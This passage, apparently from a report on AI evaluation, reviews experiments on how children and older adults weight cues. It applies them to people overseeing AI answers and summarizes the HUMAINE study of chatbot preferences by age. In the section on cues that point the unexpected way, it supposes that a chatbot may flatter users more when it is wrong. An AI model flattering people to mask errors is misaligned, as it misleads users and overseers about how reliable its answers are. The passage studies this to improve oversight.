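If a child gives beeps 60% of the weight and flashes 40%, whatever the question, the irrelevant signal has a weight of 0.4 when the child counts beeps and 0.6 when the child counts flashes, for a total of 1. Someone who ignored the irrelevant signal completely would have a total of 0. Four- and five-year-olds had a total of about 1, so their weights didn't depend on the question. Every older group gave more weight to the relevant signal but didn't fully ignore the other one.

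Adults can also learn to ignore useless cues, but this becomes harder late in life. In one experiment, 240 adults aged 18 to 90 predicted how much drink a machine would dispense from the heights of four bars. One to four of the bars were useful, depending on the group. Older adults learned to discount the useless bars as well as younger adults did, except for people over 76, who did so only in the easiest conditions.

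People have more trouble with a cue that points the opposite way from what they expect. In a related experiment with adults aged 18 to 90, some older people learned that a higher value on one cue meant a lower outcome, but very few did when a second cue worked in the usual direction. Flattery might be a cue of this kind for AI answers, if a chatbot flatters people more when it is wrong. Older raters could find it hard to learn that flattery is a bad sign and a citation a good one, though nobody in these experiments judged text.

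Herff, Zhen and colleagues (2019) compared how 40 younger and 40 older adults learn to predict events from patterns in earlier ones. Their fitted models suggested "lower but more balanced information weights in the elderly", while younger adults changed their behaviour more readily. If this applied to people overseeing AI, one bad answer would change an older person's reliance on it less than a younger person's. That could help if the AI rarely fails, but be harmful if it has just become worse.

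### Fewer cues in old age

Older adults also tend to look at fewer cues before they decide. In an experiment by Mata and colleagues (2007), 163 people, in a younger group aged 18 to 37 and an older group aged 64 to 90, inferred which of two diamonds was more valuable from cues such as size and clarity. All the cues were equally good predictors in one version of the task, while some were clearly better than others in the other version (*Ecological rationality*, 2012).

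Using fewer cues reduces accuracy much more in the first kind of task. Suppose three independent checkers are each right 70% of the time. An overseer who follows one of them is also right 70% of the time, but one who follows the majority is right 78% of the time. Now suppose one checker is right 80% of the time and the other two only 60%. Starting from even odds, the better checker's verdict justifies odds of 4 to 1, while the other two together justify only 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 to 1. The weaker two can never outweigh the better one, so an overseer who ignores them makes the same decisions as one who uses all three. Only the overseer's confidence is less accurate, since it should be 90% when all three agree and 64% when the weaker two disagree with the better one.

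Both age groups sensibly used simple strategies more often when some cues were clearly better than others. But the older adults looked up less information, took longer to process it and relied more on simple strategies in both versions of the task. Differences in fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about new problems, explained much of the difference between the age groups.

If older overseers behave similarly, they may read only one of the signals shown with an AI answer. Putting the most reliable signal first would then help them more than adding new ones.

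Older adults can have trouble setting aside a cue that usually works. *Ecological rationality* describes an experiment by Pachur and colleagues (2009), who asked Germans aged 19 to 33 and 65 to 86 to compare the sizes of cities or the frequencies of diseases. A city whose name people recognise is usually larger than one they have never heard of. Recognition is a worse guide to how common a disease is, and both groups relied on it less when comparing diseases. But some diseases, such as leprosy, are famous although hardly anyone in Germany has them, and older adults were more likely than younger ones to pick these as the more common disease. A well-known website cited under an AI answer could mislead people in the same way if the site is usually reliable but the cited page is out of date.

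Learning from experience also seems to become harder with age. In a later experiment by Mata and colleagues, people aged 60 to 79 had more trouble than people aged 19 to 34 learning from feedback which strategy worked best. They also made more errors carrying out strategies, particularly when they had to combine many cues. The same researchers' meta-analysis of risky choices found systematic age differences when people had to learn the probabilities by trial and error, but not when they could read them. Telling older overseers how accurate a checker is might therefore reduce age differences more than letting them find out for themselves. Telling people wouldn't necessarily lead to good weights at any age, since the people who judged moving dots were hardly better at using advice after seeing how accurate their advisers were.

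Most of these experiments compared people in their twenties with people around 70. They can't separate the effects of ageing from those of growing up at a different time, and they would miss any change that reverses in middle age. An experiment on forgiveness, which used Norman Anderson's method with 236 people from adolescence to old age, found such a reversal. Willingness to forgive rose with age overall, but whether the offender had undone the harm mattered more to young adolescents and the very old than to the middle-aged. Comparing only the youngest and oldest groups might have missed this change in the cue's effect.

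### Which chatbots each age group prefers

The recruitment company Prolific ran the largest comparison of how age groups judge AI. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* describes the project, HUMAINE, in which 23,404 people in the United States and Britain compared 28 models. The researchers recruited from 22 overlapping groups defined by age, ethnicity or politics in each country. The age groups were 18–34, 35–54 and 55 or over.

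Each participant chose a topic and chatted with two anonymous models side by side. Both models received the same messages, and participants had to send at least three. They then said which model was better, or called a tie, on four qualities and overall.

The researchers fitted a version of the Bradley–Terry model that allows for ties and for differences between groups. For a given rater, model A's lead over model B is

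η = (θ_A − θ_B) + (u_A − u_B) / √3,

where θ is a model's general score and u is the sum of its adjustments for the rater's age, ethnicity and politics. The chances that the rater prefers A, calls a tie or prefers B are in the ratio e^η : ν : e^−η, where ν is larger for qualities on which people often call ties.

They then ranked the models separately for each group and measured the average distance between a model's rank in that group and its overall rank.

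| Characteristic | Average shift in rank, out of 28 places |
|---|---|
| Age | 2.8 |
| Politics | 1.5 |
| Ethnicity | 1.3 |

Of the three characteristics studied, which didn't include education or gender, age was the main source of disagreement. Magistral Medium, a 2025 model from the French company Mistral, ranked first in the United States and second in Britain among people aged 18 to 34. Among people aged 55 or over, it ranked fifth in the United States and tenth in Britain. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which ranked first overall, did better with older people, who put it first in both countries.

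Ranks can make small differences look large. Many of the lower-ranked models had almost the same score, so a slight change in preference could move one of them several places. But this applies to all three characteristics, so it doesn't explain why age shifted the ranks most.

The effect of age may also depend on a person's ethnicity or politics, and a model that only adds the adjustments can't capture this. When the researchers checked how often people called ties, the results for combinations of age and ethnicity in the United States differed from the sum of the separate effects, but by no more than 2 percentage points.

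The oldest group was also broad, with a single adjustment covering both a 55-year-old office worker and an 85-year-old, although the experiments on learning found the biggest difficulties after about 75. People who take paid studies online are probably also more comfortable with computers than others their age. The researchers adjusted their results to match census figures, but that can't correct for differences in experience with technology.

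### Ties on trust

People rated the models as tied on "trust, ethics and safety" in 65% of comparisons, but as tied overall in only 10%. The models may have been about equally trustworthy, or the conversations may have given people little chance to notice a difference. Most participants wanted information on subjects such as health, sport and cooking, and few of these chats would have tested a model's ethics.

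People may give trust a lot of weight even though models often tie on it. Suppose a rater gives trust 80% of the weight and style 20%. If both models score 70 on trust, but one scores 80 on style and the other 60, their overall scores are 72 and 68, and style alone decides the winner. Trust could still dominate the choice if one model said something dangerous.

Older people called ties more often. The rate of ties for overall winner rose from 9.7% among people aged 18 to 34 to 12.5% among those aged 55 or over. The rate rose from 32% to 39% for task performance and reasoning, but was 17–20% at every age for communication style. Older participants may have noticed fewer differences in reasoning, or they may have needed a bigger difference before naming a winner.

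### Topics, values or weights

Age groups in HUMAINE could disagree for at least three reasons. Younger and older people may ask about different things, see the same feature of an answer differently, or give that feature different weights.

Differences in topic alone could lead younger and older people to rank two models in opposite orders, even if they judged every conversation alike. Suppose people of every age prefer model A to model B in 60% of conversations about sport and 40% of conversations about health. If 70% of younger people's conversations are about sport and the rest about health, they will prefer model A 54% of the time (0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 40). If those proportions are reversed for older people, they will prefer it 46% of the time.

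The HUMAINE researchers had an AI sort the conversations by topic, but they didn't report topics by age. Their data are public, so someone could compare age groups within a single topic. Even then, any remaining difference between age groups could come from values or weights, because each age adjustment applies to a whole model rather than to a feature such as its tone.

Magistral's results are limited evidence about the weights. Across all participants, it ranked second for how smoothly it handled a conversation, seventh for task performance and reasoning, and twelfth for trust, ethics and safety. A higher ranking from younger people could mean that they gave more weight to smooth conversation, but it could equally mean that they rated its reasoning higher than older people did.

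A researcher could roughly test this with the public data by estimating, for each age group, how strongly the verdicts on the four qualities predict the overall winner. If reasoning predicted older people's choices better and smoothness predicted younger people's, that would be some evidence for different weights, but not conclusive evidence, because people who like a model overall may mark it as better on everything. In a pilot study with 514 Americans, ratings of supposedly separate qualities, such as effectiveness and reasoning, were so closely related that the researchers merged them.

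Surveys of how much older people trust AI, for example for health information, are even weaker evidence about weights. They measure a general attitude, which could affect the initial impression of an answer without changing how much weight people give to citations or a failed check. Low trust can also go with a strong response to a cue, as it did for several groups in Li and Aral's experiment on AI search.

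An experiment designed to compare weights across backgrounds could also compare them across ages. It should include middle-aged people, divide those over 55 into narrower age bands, and record which cues each person opened, since older adults may skip some.
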